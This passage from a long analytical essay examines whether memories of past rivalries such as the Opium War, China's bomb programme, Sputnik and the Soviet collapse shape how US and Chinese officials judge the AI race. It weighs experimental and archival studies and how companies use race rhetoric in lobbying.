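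In a 2017 article, Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, applied a version of the saying to military AI, warning that "being backward means being under the control of others". Wang thought the United States was using AI to widen its lead over possible opponents and wanted China to catch up urgently. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, quotes the article.

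China's leader uses similar language, but to argue for self-reliance. Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, told leading scientists that others still controlled some of China's key technologies. He linked self-reliance to the "rejuvenation of the nation", the party's usual term for recovering from the humiliation. But he did not cite the Opium War in this argument, and he listed AI as only one of several technologies, including quantum technology and biotechnology.

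The speech is good evidence of what Xi wants but much weaker evidence that the nineteenth century is the reason, since American export controls would give any government a motive to make its own chips. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, said in September 2026 that "we can't be at the mercy of others forever", according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*. He was complaining about suppliers who offer a chip one day and refuse it the next, which had happened to Huawei within the past few years.

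Chinese leaders have also talked about foreign hostility for decades without always acting on it. Deng Xiaoping warned senior officials in September 1989 that plenty of people wanted to do China harm, and his successors repeated the warning. According to China Leadership Monitor, the warnings seemed to have no real effect on China's grand strategy for many years.

Translation adds another difficulty. Xi's speech repeatedly uses the word *qiangguo*, literally "strong nation". The translator, working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rendered it as "world power" or "powerhouse" depending on the context, and explained this in a footnote. Someone who reads only the English and skips the footnote could easily take the first as a plan for global dominance and the second as industrial policy, without realizing that both translate the same word.

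### Two bombs, one satellite

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build an atomic bomb. Two years later it refused to hand over a sample weapon, and in 1960 it called its experts home. China carried on, testing an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launching a satellite in April 1970. Chinese people call the effort, which also produced missiles, "two bombs, one satellite". They remember it as proof that a poor country can make what foreigners refuse to sell it, if the state concentrates enough people and money on the job.

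The Soviets had given a lot of help before they left, including missiles and work on the plant that enriched the uranium for the first bomb. Most of the leading Chinese scientists had also trained abroad. Yu Min, who led the work on the hydrogen bomb, was an exception, which makes him a natural hero for people who are proud of DeepSeek. An editorial in Taiwan's Taipei Times (2025) quotes an unnamed Chinese admirer who compared Yu to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who was also educated entirely in China. A single quotation doesn't show how many Chinese people make this comparison. The editorial also notes that during the Cultural Revolution Yu faced death threats, and that political persecution reached the plant where he and his colleagues had developed the bombs.

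Officials mostly borrow the way the programme was organised. In April 2025 Xi led a meeting on AI of the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. He wanted China to achieve superiority in AI and improve its own chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official report. He also called for new laws and better monitoring of AI's risks. China would use its "new whole national system" to overcome bottlenecks such as advanced chips, according to Zheng's *China to harness nation’s resources to AI self-reliance ambitions*.

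Many Chinese people associate the old whole-nation system with nuclear weapons. The new system is supposed to leave more room for companies, and in his 2024 speech Xi gave markets the "decisive role" in allocating resources for science and technology. CSET's translation of the speech renders the new system's name as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which sounds much less like wartime mobilisation than "whole-nation system" does.

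A more direct comparison appeared in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal described a committee on AI chips under the vice premier, Ding Xuexiang. According to a Polish summary of the story, Spider's Web's *"Kto nie używa krajowych chipów, jest zdrajcą". Pekin odpala tryb atomowy* (2026), the committee was meant to work like the nuclear weapons teams of the 1960s. The best companies and laboratories supplied specialists, and each group took one part of the problem, such as chip design, fast memory or manufacturing. Ding reportedly warned AI companies that anyone who resisted using Chinese chips was a traitor. Much of this happened in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the nuclear comparison came from Ding or the reporters.

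The bomb may be a poor model for chips. China's armed forces needed only a few bombs and did not have to sell them, whereas AI companies need huge numbers of chips good enough to compete with foreign rivals. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new paying customers two days after releasing its model Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing power, according to Spider's Web. In April 2026 Ding again insisted that China would build its own AI industry from the chips up. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, objected that China could not create a chip industry by "starving its only customers".

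Chinese commentators disagree about whether foreign pressure helps China. After DeepSeek's success, an article on the state news site Xinhuanet argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own, as Liu and Widder report. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more careful in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She expects pressure to raise costs first, then encourage Chinese substitutes, and lead to a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She thinks pressure could make the gap permanent if companies merely duplicate each other's work or make inferior copies. Her account seems more realistic, because people remember the bomb programme for having succeeded, so it may not show what pressure usually does.

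### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* suggests the timing was no coincidence, because the prospect of losing to the Americans would have terrified Beijing. It adds that people then called China's plan a Sputnik moment for Washington.

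The Lancaster study attributes the description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" to international analysts. They were applying an American memory to China, so the phrase doesn't show that Chinese officials were thinking about Sputnik. But AlphaGo did make a strong impression on China's armed forces. Hu Xiaofeng, of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University, co-wrote an article on how the program worked and how armies might use the same methods. It was the most cited and most downloaded article in the study.

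In another article, Hu argued that China could catch up in machinery by buying better equipment, and in information technology by putting in enough time. He warned that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time. This resembles the American argument that even a short lead could be decisive, though Hu also advised against hoping for quick success.

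AlphaGo probably mattered less to Chinese policy than the Sputnik comparison implies. Ke's defeat came only two months before China released its 2017 plan, too late to have started the process, though Lee's might have helped. Chinese military writers were also reacting to the "Third Offset", a Pentagon strategy announced in late 2014 to keep America's military lead through new technology. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as the start of an American national strategy. Some analysts found that China's plan closely resembled these reports, from its broad aims to its detailed recommendations.

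### What 140 military articles show

The Lancaster study searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. It found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. The study reviewed every article, then used a Chinese program called Weiciyun to count words and find which ones most often came before and after "USA".

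Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mentioned the United States. It was one of the 20 most common words and came up more often than all other countries combined. Russia, Europe and Japan followed far behind. Common phrases included "the US proposes" and "the US publishes", which fits the study's conclusion that Chinese writers treat America as a model to copy as well as a rival. The earliest article, from 1988, described American computer systems that helped commanders make decisions, and said China should feel "some sense of urgency" about studying them. Chinese military writers then took little interest in the subject until 2015.

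The articles rate China's progress quite low. One calls China's use of AI in military training "relatively weak", and another ranks the country behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical applications. Nearly all call for China to move faster. An exception is a 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who thought reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces.

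The word counts are reliable, but the study describes no fixed categories for sorting the articles' arguments and no check by a second reader. Its claims about Chinese anxiety and admiration therefore depend on its authors' judgement. Searching by title also favoured writers who already cared about military AI, a limitation the study notes. The study did not count references to history, so it can't show how often these writers think about the Opium War or the bomb.

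The articles may also exaggerate how far behind China is. Many of their authors worked for institutions that would receive money if Beijing decided to catch up, just as the US Air Force stood to gain from fears of a missile gap. A separate study by CSET found that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States to justify faster research. All 140 articles were also open to foreign readers. According to the study of these articles, they offer insight into the Chinese military's official position but do not represent it. They reveal even less about what Xi privately believes. The CIA's alarm about Soviet cybernetics came from reading too much into similar writings.

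The study stops in 2022, but some Chinese analysts still use American plans as a guide to what China should do. Li and Yang (2025) examined Stargate, an American project to build giant data centres, in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a paper for a project commissioned by the science ministry. They thought Stargate was meant to speed up work on AGI and so secure America's technological dominance. They recommended more research money, breakthroughs in core technologies, better efforts to bring Chinese talent home and more international cooperation. Their summary of the argument doesn't mention any earlier race, and the argument doesn't depend on one.

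### The Soviet collapse

After the Soviet Union fell in 1991, Chinese leaders reportedly ordered detailed studies of what had gone wrong. The political scientist Minxin Pei writes in *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US* that Chinese researchers counted the costly arms race with America among the biggest Soviet mistakes. This was not necessarily the main lesson. Pei's earlier German Marshall Fund article, *China is Losing the New Cold War*, says that government think tanks put much of the blame on the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for not being ruthless enough. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* adds that the collapse, together with the protests of 1989, taught the Chinese Communist Party to detect social grievances early. That lesson gives the party a reason to want AI to monitor Chinese citizens, regardless of what the United States does.

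In the Chinese account, the Soviet Union lost the Cold War partly because it agreed to race, while many Americans believe the United States won by racing hard. *The Fudan Fulcrum*, an essay by Deal published by the Reagan Foundation, credits President Ronald Reagan with a series of actions that "propelled the United States to victory".

Both accounts assume that the race ruined the Soviet economy, but historians disagree about whether it did. The Strategist's *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union* blames decades of economic stagnation and notes that some people blame the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The evidence of economic harm is particularly weak for Reagan's 1983 missile defence programme, nicknamed "Star Wars". In 2017 Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, found from Soviet documents that the Soviet Union had quickly looked for ways to avoid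 matching the programme, such as missiles that could get past the defences.

Chinese writers returned to Star Wars in 2025, when President Trump announced a missile shield called Golden Dome. A review by Air University (2025), the US Air Force's education centre, found that Chinese reactions were overwhelmingly negative. Writers warned that the shield would weaken deterrence and could start an arms race in space. In China Daily, the military commentator Hao Tian called it a Cold War relic. Another article in the same feature, headlined "Don't get drawn into a US-stirred arms race", said there was no need to exaggerate Golden Dome into a second Star Wars.

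China responded to the original programme by trying to catch up in strategic technologies, but it stayed out of the most expensive contest and did not try to match the programme itself. In March 1986 four scientists who had worked on the bombs and the satellite wrote to Deng Xiaoping, urging him to invest in strategic technologies. Deng agreed, and that November the government launched Project 863, which covered seven fields, from biology to energy, according to China Daily.

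Chinese texts that apply the Soviet lesson directly to AI are hard to find. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, comes close in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, though he does not mention the Soviet arms race. He compares America's pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and its AI investment to the internet bubble of the late 1990s. He expects the new bubble to burst by 2030. He argues that China should concentrate on practical uses and offer cheap, open models to developing countries, a strategy he likens to Mao's plan to win the countryside before the cities.

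But Di also wants China to win those countries over with subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and to sell at a loss if necessary. This could also become a costly contest. According to Project Syndicate, the Soviet Union also made the mistake of spending heavily on foreign governments that had little strategic value.

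## Evidence that memory changes how threats are judged

Someone with little direct evidence about China can reasonably use the behaviour of earlier rivals as a starting estimate. Memory has overridden a material assessment only if good evidence later arrives and the judgement doesn't change. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, because two people who start from different memories can both respond sensibly to the same report and still disagree.

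To show that memory overrode the evidence, a researcher has to show both that people failed to respond to good evidence and that a memory was the reason, and researchers have rarely managed both. The Cold War estimates illustrate the difficulty. Even the US Air Force cut its estimate of Soviet missiles by more than half between June and September 1961, so it did respond to better evidence, though not enough. The CIA analysts who dismissed the Bitterfeld calcium shipments hardly changed their view, but the reason was an old geological estimate, not a memory of an earlier race or war.

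### What small countries learned from the world wars

The best statistical evidence from real decisions comes from small countries' peacetime choices between staying neutral and allying with a great power. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Dan Reiter (1994) tested two explanations for these choices in the twentieth century. Balance of threat theory predicts that a country will look for allies when it faces a dangerous neighbour. The other explanation is that a country repeats whatever worked for it in the last world war and abandons whatever failed.

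Reiter found that a country's own wartime experience was a very powerful predictor of whether it chose alliance or neutrality. The level of threat had only marginal effects, and these may have run opposite to what balance of threat theory predicts. He counted neutrality as a failure if the country was invaded anyway. He judged alliances by comparing what a country lost in the war with what it gained in the peace settlement, both measured by population, and admitted that this was crude. He also assumed that each world war erased the lessons of earlier ones, since otherwise there would be no limit to the events that might have shaped a country's beliefs.

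The pattern is clear in northern Europe. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War, escaped invasion, and remained neutral afterwards. Germany invaded all three in 1940, and in 1949 all three helped to found NATO. Nobody invaded Sweden or Switzerland in either war, and neither joined NATO at the time. Belgium was neutral when Germany invaded it in 1914, and it made a military agreement with France in 1920. But it broke off the agreement in 1936, mainly because of domestic politics, and Reiter counts this as a failure for his theory.

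Reiter measured what governments did, not what they believed, so this finding does not establish that memory overrode their perception of threat. A Dutch minister in the 1930s could have seen how dangerous Germany was and still thought that an alliance with France would make an invasion more likely. Wartime experience is also good evidence about some material facts, including geography that stays the same for decades. Switzerland had the same mountains in 1914, 1939 and 1949, and a country that learns from an invasion that it lies on a route its neighbour wants to use will still lie there twenty years later.

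Other researchers have suggested that countries were keener on alliances after 1945 because power was distributed differently among the great powers. Reiter replied that this might explain the general trend but not why some small countries joined alliances while others stayed neutral. That is a good answer, though geography could also explain some of these differences.

Countries' heavy reliance on their own experience is the part of the finding that best fits overriding. Reiter points out that a small country would get a less biased picture by looking at what had happened to all small countries. In 1945, Swedes could see that neutrality had failed Norway and Denmark, even though it had kept Sweden out of the war. A government that gives more weight to its own good luck than to its neighbours' experience is ignoring good evidence, unless it has a reason to think its own case is different.

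Reiter (1996), in *Crucible of Beliefs*, makes the stronger claim that leaders ignore the level of international threat and concentrate on avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes. The statistics in the 1994 article don't fully support this, because they suggest that threat probably did make some difference. A footnote there compares a model containing only the two measures of wartime experience with one that adds seven variables, mainly measures of threat. The fuller model fitted the choices better, by a margin just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

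It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the races people cite in arguments over AI. Reiter's lessons come from major events that countries experienced firsthand. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Donald Trump was eleven, Chuck Schumer was six and Xi Jinping was four, and many of the people who run AI companies had not been born. If Reiter is right, these leaders should learn more from recent experience than from Sputnik or the Opium War. Huawei's recent loss of foreign chip suppliers is a much better candidate for a formative event.

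### Which evidence leaders notice

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied both officials' beliefs and their actions. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union, first during Jimmy Carter's presidency and then during Ronald Reagan's.

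She found that intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from weapons counts, because they had worked for years to collect that kind of information. Leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side. They sometimes disregarded actions that had required large sacrifices from the adversary and so were better evidence of what it wanted.

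Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in 1988, after several meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan told reporters in Moscow that he had been talking about another time and another era. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary for most of those years, saw much the same Soviet behaviour and stayed suspicious.

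Reagan is a counterexample to the simple claim that memory overrides new evidence. He had opposed communism for decades, yet he changed his mind when Soviet policy was changing. Chamberlain also changed his mind, but on poor evidence. A changed judgement isn't necessarily a good one, which is why the test has to specify good evidence. Reagan and Weinberger had also lived through the same history, so a shared memory of appeasement or the early Cold War can't explain why Reagan changed his view and Weinberger didn't.

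Yarhi-Milo studied only three cases, and two of them concern the same pair of countries. She was also studying attention in general, so her findings don't isolate the effect of remembered events. But if American leaders today resemble the ones she studied, Trump's impressions of Xi from their three meetings in 2026 could matter more than any estimate of China's computing power. Analysts who count chips, meanwhile, could wrongly assume that a country which builds many data centres must intend to dominate.

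### What a reminder can do

Archives can't show what Reagan would have thought without his memories, but experiments can get closer because the researcher decides at random who is reminded of the past. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science students a made-up international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Every student read about a small democracy threatened by an aggressive neighbour, and only details irrelevant to the decision varied. In one version, refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars, which recalled the Second World War and so the failure to stop Hitler at Munich. In another, they were fleeing in small boats, which recalled Vietnam.

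Students who read the version with cues that recalled the 1930s recommended a tougher American response. None of the cues was a reason for or against intervening, so the students can't have been sensibly using the past as a starting estimate. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports that such effects appear even when people don't explicitly see the two situations as similar.

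One objection is that the participants were students. Gilovich partly answers this with two companion experiments on people who knew their subject well. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. But all three groups were tiny, and a coach rating a player is very different from a minister judging a rival. The students also gave their advice only once, without discussion, intelligence reports or further evidence. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant memory can shift a judgement, but not whether the shift would persist after a good briefing.

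Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,282 people, most of them Belgian, British or French, using events that were then in the news. In the first two, participants read one of two lessons about the origins of the Second World War, either that the Allies had been too harsh with Germany at Versailles in 1919 or that they had been too soft at Munich in 1938. They then read an invented newspaper article describing American policy in the nuclear talks with Iran as either tough or conciliatory. If the lesson carried over, participants who read about Munich should have expected a conciliatory policy to end badly, and those who read about Versailles should have expected the same of a tough policy.

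The historical lesson had no overall effect. It seemed to matter only to people who said they knew little about Iran and the news. In the second experiment, better-informed people who read about Munich leaned against its lesson.

A third experiment used the American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some participants read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others that they had prevented something worse. The first group reportedly expected less from Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State, regardless of how much they knew about it. The article's table of unadjusted averages shows the opposite, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled. The fourth experiment compared Catalonia's independence referendum with Kosovo's and found no effect. In both versions, Kosovo's referendum had contributed to war, so the two lessons may have been too similar to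 produce different predictions.

When they combined all four, the correlation between lesson and prediction was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people whose knowledge was well below average, it was 0.12, which accounts for between one and two percent of the differences in their predictions.

This is what one would expect if people mostly use lessons as a starting estimate and set them aside when they know more about the present case. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, however, which weakens this evidence. People mostly rated their own knowledge, and when the fourth experiment tested it with true-or-false questions, knowledge made no difference. The researchers also raised the possibility that real experts are as easily swayed as novices, which would fit with how often well-informed officials use analogies, but they found no sign of this in their data.

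If people do rely less on analogies as they learn more about an event, analogies should matter most in the first days after a surprise, which is when Schumer brought up Sputnik. Waiting a few weeks before committing money should therefore help an official resist a bad analogy. Officials can often wait when they are responding to a chatbot, but they may not be able to when they are responding to an invasion.

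### Remembering a real enemy

Russia is a closer problem for Georgians than Iran was for most Belgians. It fought a war with Georgia in 2008 and has kept troops in two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Kupatadze and Zeitzoff (2019), in *In the Shadow of Conflict*, surveyed people in areas that differed in how much fighting they had seen and how many displaced people they had taken in. The researchers reminded a randomly chosen group of respondents of past Russian aggression.

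People who received the reminder saw Russia as more threatening, were somewhat angrier at it, and were more supportive of a hardline foreign policy. People who had been exposed to violence themselves also saw more threat, but the exposure affected the policies they supported only indirectly, through the extra fear and anger. This fits poorly with Reiter's view that first-hand experience is what counts, and it suggests that a politician who keeps bringing up an old humiliation might harden opinion even among people who never lived through it.

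The reminder contained nothing new about Russia's current strength or plans, so perceived threat depended partly on what people happened to have in mind. This doesn't show that they were mistaken. A Georgian who has just thought about the 2008 war may judge Russia more accurately than one who hasn't, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gives little reason to think the worried group overestimated the threat. The study also didn't test which participants would respond to good evidence that Russia had become less dangerous.

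A later Georgian survey by Carey and Brandsch (2024) shows how much present conditions matter among people who share a national memory. The line around Abkhazia is fortified, while the one around South Ossetia is ambiguous. People living near the South Ossetian line were much more likely to worry about border security, yet they were the least likely to demand a firmer stand as Russian-backed forces gradually pushed the line forward. The authors call their study exploratory, and the two areas differ in other ways. But if the finding is right, fear sometimes makes people more cautious, so a memory that raises fear won't always raise the demand for weapons.

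*Historical Beliefs and the Perception of Threat in Northeast Asia* (2009), by Peter Gries and colleagues, surveyed people in China, Japan and South Korea, whose governments still quarrel over textbooks and war memorials. The survey covered beliefs about the region's past, including Japanese colonialism and the older system in which neighbouring rulers paid tribute to China's emperor. People's beliefs about that past correlated with how threatening they found each other's countries.

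It is hard to tell whether the memory or the fear came first. Someone in Seoul who fears Japan today has a motive to take the darkest view of what Japan did a century ago, and schools or newspapers can teach both attitudes at once. The Georgian experiment avoids this problem because it assigned the reminder at random. Gries and colleagues included China, which the Georgian experiment did not, but they too asked about neighbours with a history of invasion rather than competitors in technology. The people they surveyed also did not decide Chinese policy.

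### Why a stronger country may be more afraid

Some people rely on their prior beliefs about rivals more than others do, and Caleb Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) that feeling powerful is one reason. Psychologists have found that people with power over others tend to trust their instincts and stereotypes, while people without it watch the powerful closely because the powerful control what happens to them. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues found in nine studies that power also makes people more distrustful and more supportive of punishments meant to deter. If the same is true of people who identify with a strong state, its strength would make them feel less safe, contrary to what most international relations theory assumes.

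In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All were told that there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually use it against their country. Half were told that their country was much more powerful and had a 90 percent chance of destroying the programme if it attacked. The rest were told that the two countries were about equally powerful and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Those who imagined leading the stronger country rated the threat higher, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

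The rise was larger among people who had said beforehand that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China. Of two people who are equally suspicious, the one who feels stronger apparently gives that suspicion more weight. This is the result most relevant to memory, but it doesn't show where the suspicion came from, which could be the century of humiliation, recent news or a distrustful temperament.

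Pomeroy repeated the exercise in May 2024 with 1,434 Americans, adding a weak country with a 5 percent chance of a successful attack. People leading the strong country rated the neighbour as more likely to have aggressive intentions than people leading the weak one did, by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to attack, by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. They felt more urgency and more confidence in their own assessment, and Pomeroy used a statistical analysis to attribute the extra fear to this more instinctive way of thinking.

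That last inference is weak because one of the three signs of instinctive thinking was agreeing that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Someone who carefully calculated the odds would also agree more readily when the chance of success was 90 percent than when it was 5 percent. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate people who relied on instinct from people who recognized a good option.

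Pomeroy also uses interviews conducted in Moscow in 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and military officers. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger under Vladimir Putin were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Pomeroy controlled for membership in the ruling party, but people can believe the government's whole account, in which Russia is both resurgent and surrounded by enemies, without joining the party, so both views could still come from that account.

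For the United States, he analysed 300 volumes of declassified Cold War documents, containing more than 142 million words. A computer model found that phrases about a hostile Soviet Union, China or Viet Cong were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Officials wrote these documents in private, so they were not trying to frighten voters. But his words for strength included "capability" and "capacity", which military analysts use constantly when writing about any threat, so some of the association may come from their professional vocabulary.

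Pomeroy cites two experiments whose results differ from his. In one, by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, people with the stronger army saw less military threat. In the other, by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, the military balance did not affect support for an attack. The effect of power on fear is therefore unsettled, and where Pomeroy finds an effect in his own experiments, it is small.

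If he is right, it would help explain why so many Americans who believe the United States leads in AI are still so afraid of China. It would also count against Amodei's hope that a longer lead would let America slow down, since a longer lead would make people more inclined to trust their suspicions. Pomeroy similarly thinks that building up American power in general will make Americans feel more threatened by China. But a country can be safer while its citizens feel less safe, so this is not by itself an argument against having more chips.

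Pomeroy's theory is less informative about Beijing. Because China is behind in AI, the theory implies that its officials should study the United States carefully and with an open mind. Chinese military writers do follow America closely, which fits the theory but would also fit ordinary copying. But Pomeroy finds that a sense of rising power also increases fear. Americans who read that their country had gained power over the past ten years were more likely to say it faced many threats than those who read that it had lost power. China is weaker than the United States but rising, and these experiments don't show whether the sense of weakness or the sense of rising power would have more influence.

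In one of his smaller experiments, on the actual US-China rivalry, Americans read about a future crisis over Taiwan. Those he randomly assigned to time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat with aggressive aims. David Sacks's view that every month counts puts officials under similar pressure over a longer period, though a few minutes of hurry in an online survey may not have much in common with a year of it in government.

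### No direct test on AI policymakers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether memories of earlier arms races change how AI policymakers judge a rival. Existing studies concern wars, invasions and nuclear bombs, and their participants are mostly students and citizens. Researchers who studied real leaders, such as Reiter and Yarhi-Milo, could not vary what those leaders remembered. Case studies such as Yuen Foong Khong's work on American decisions in Vietnam have the same limitation.

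To test whether memory overrides evidence or only sets a starting point, researchers could recruit officials and AI company staff and remind a random half of them of Sputnik or the German atomic bomb. All participants would estimate how far China was from matching the best American models, then estimate again after seeing the same solid evidence about Chinese chips and models. If memory only sets a starting point, the two groups' estimates should differ at first and move closer after they see the evidence. If memory overrides evidence, the reminded group should keep its first estimate. Repeating the experiment in Beijing, with reminders of the Opium War or the Soviet collapse, would show whether the effect depends on the country or the particular memory.

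Finding enough participants would be much harder. A researcher would need about 540 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12, the size Ghilani and colleagues found among their less-informed participants. Detecting the 0.04 they found overall would take about 4,900. Far fewer people than that decide AI policy in Washington and Beijing combined, and Chinese officials are unlikely to answer a foreign academic's questionnaire. A study of a few dozen senior officials could detect only a large effect.

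The researcher would also have to decide what counts as good evidence. Satellite photographs could settle whether there was a big missile gap, but test scores settle much less about AI. One official may regard a six-month lead as comfortable and another may regard it as almost nothing, without either clearly ignoring the facts.

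## Whether leaders reason from the past or use it to persuade

The experiments on reminders test whether recalling a past event changes people's judgement. But a senator can also decide what to ask for first and then find a past event that supports it, as Chuck Schumer may have done with Sputnik and Ted Cruz with the internet boom. If that is how it usually works, correcting popular errors about the missile gap might not change AI budgets.

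Sceptics about the influence of historical memory think that governments compete because of power, commercial interest and uncertainty about each other, and that leaders cite the past afterwards to justify what they would have done anyway. A minister can sincerely believe such a comparison even if it played no part in the decision.

### Competition without Sputnik

Even if everyone in Washington and Beijing forgot the twentieth century, the United States and China would still have the world's two largest economies, and the security dilemma would still give each a reason to worry about what the other might do with better AI. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis (Kot, 2025), reviews several theories that explain rivalry by conditions like these. In one, by Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, a rising state has to innovate to keep growing, and the dominant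 state responds by cutting off its supply of technology. This theory describes the last few years reasonably well without relying on memories of events like Sputnik.

A theory this general explains why the two countries compete but explains little about how. Kot tries to explain one policy, American export controls, by how easily American officials could distinguish civilian from military uses of technology in China. That depends on the technology, how far Chinese companies have to obey the state, and how closely civilian and military industries work together. In Kot's account, officials allow sales to civilians but not to the army when they think they can tell the difference, and otherwise restrict sales to everyone.

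Under Mao, American officials saw no useful difference between civilian and military buyers in China, and from the Korean War until 1971 the United States sold the country almost nothing. In the 1990s China gave private companies more room and turned many state enterprises into corporations, and American rules began to treat civilian and military buyers differently. A 1996 rule let companies export computers to China without a licence up to a certain computing power, and that limit was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. Then Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion", the pooling of civilian and military resources, a national strategy. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the main American export blacklist for helping China's military rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the United States stopped relying on lists of names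 and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

Those officials were responding to things they could partly check, and their suspicion had a much better basis in AI than in Chinese industry generally. By official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies did any military development or production in 2016, which makes the suspicion look exaggerated. But Kot also cites a CSET study of the Chinese military's AI purchases in 2020, in which private technology companies made up 61 percent of the known suppliers.

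The explanation has gaps. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a stronger China to worry the Soviet Union, and it did not care whether the buyers were civilians. The 2019 sanctions on Huawei, which began the steep rise in listings, mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. Kot studied only one country, and says growing fear of China may have produced both the suspicion of Chinese companies and the controls. If so, the source of that fear is still unexplained, and memory is one possibility.

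Kot thinks American officials in the 1990s were overconfident about how separate China's companies were from its government, even though Beijing had kept important means of control. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Western commentators took this as a sign that trade would gradually make China liberal too. That lesson may have influenced the officials' material assessment before anyone had a policy to defend. Kot's thesis offers this only as a likely explanation and doesn't test it, but it fits Dan Reiter's finding that governments learn most from big events they have just lived through.

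### What companies gain from a race

Some sceptics ask who benefits when Washington believes in a race. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, observed that the loudest talk of a race came from that industry and the American defence establishment. "When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, collects the evidence, and Liu's article in Transformer sets out much of it.

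In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing Senate scrutiny over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

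Companies have also used the rivalry to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against any AI rules. At Cruz's Senate hearing in May 2025, he and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both wanted to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

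OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, to get government departments to buy more AI, and to relax copyright limits on training data. OpenAI probably wanted these policies before it connected them to China, since the same argument supports all of them and it is hard to believe that thinking about China led anyone to its position on copyright.

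The same argument also supports opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America wins, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that legislators, officials and executives at a Washington conference in September 2025 agreed that the United States must beat China in AI, but agreed on very little else. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told the audience that the country still needed a "metric for winning". People who agree that America must win the race still disagree about whether to sell chips to China, so that shared goal doesn't determine their policies.

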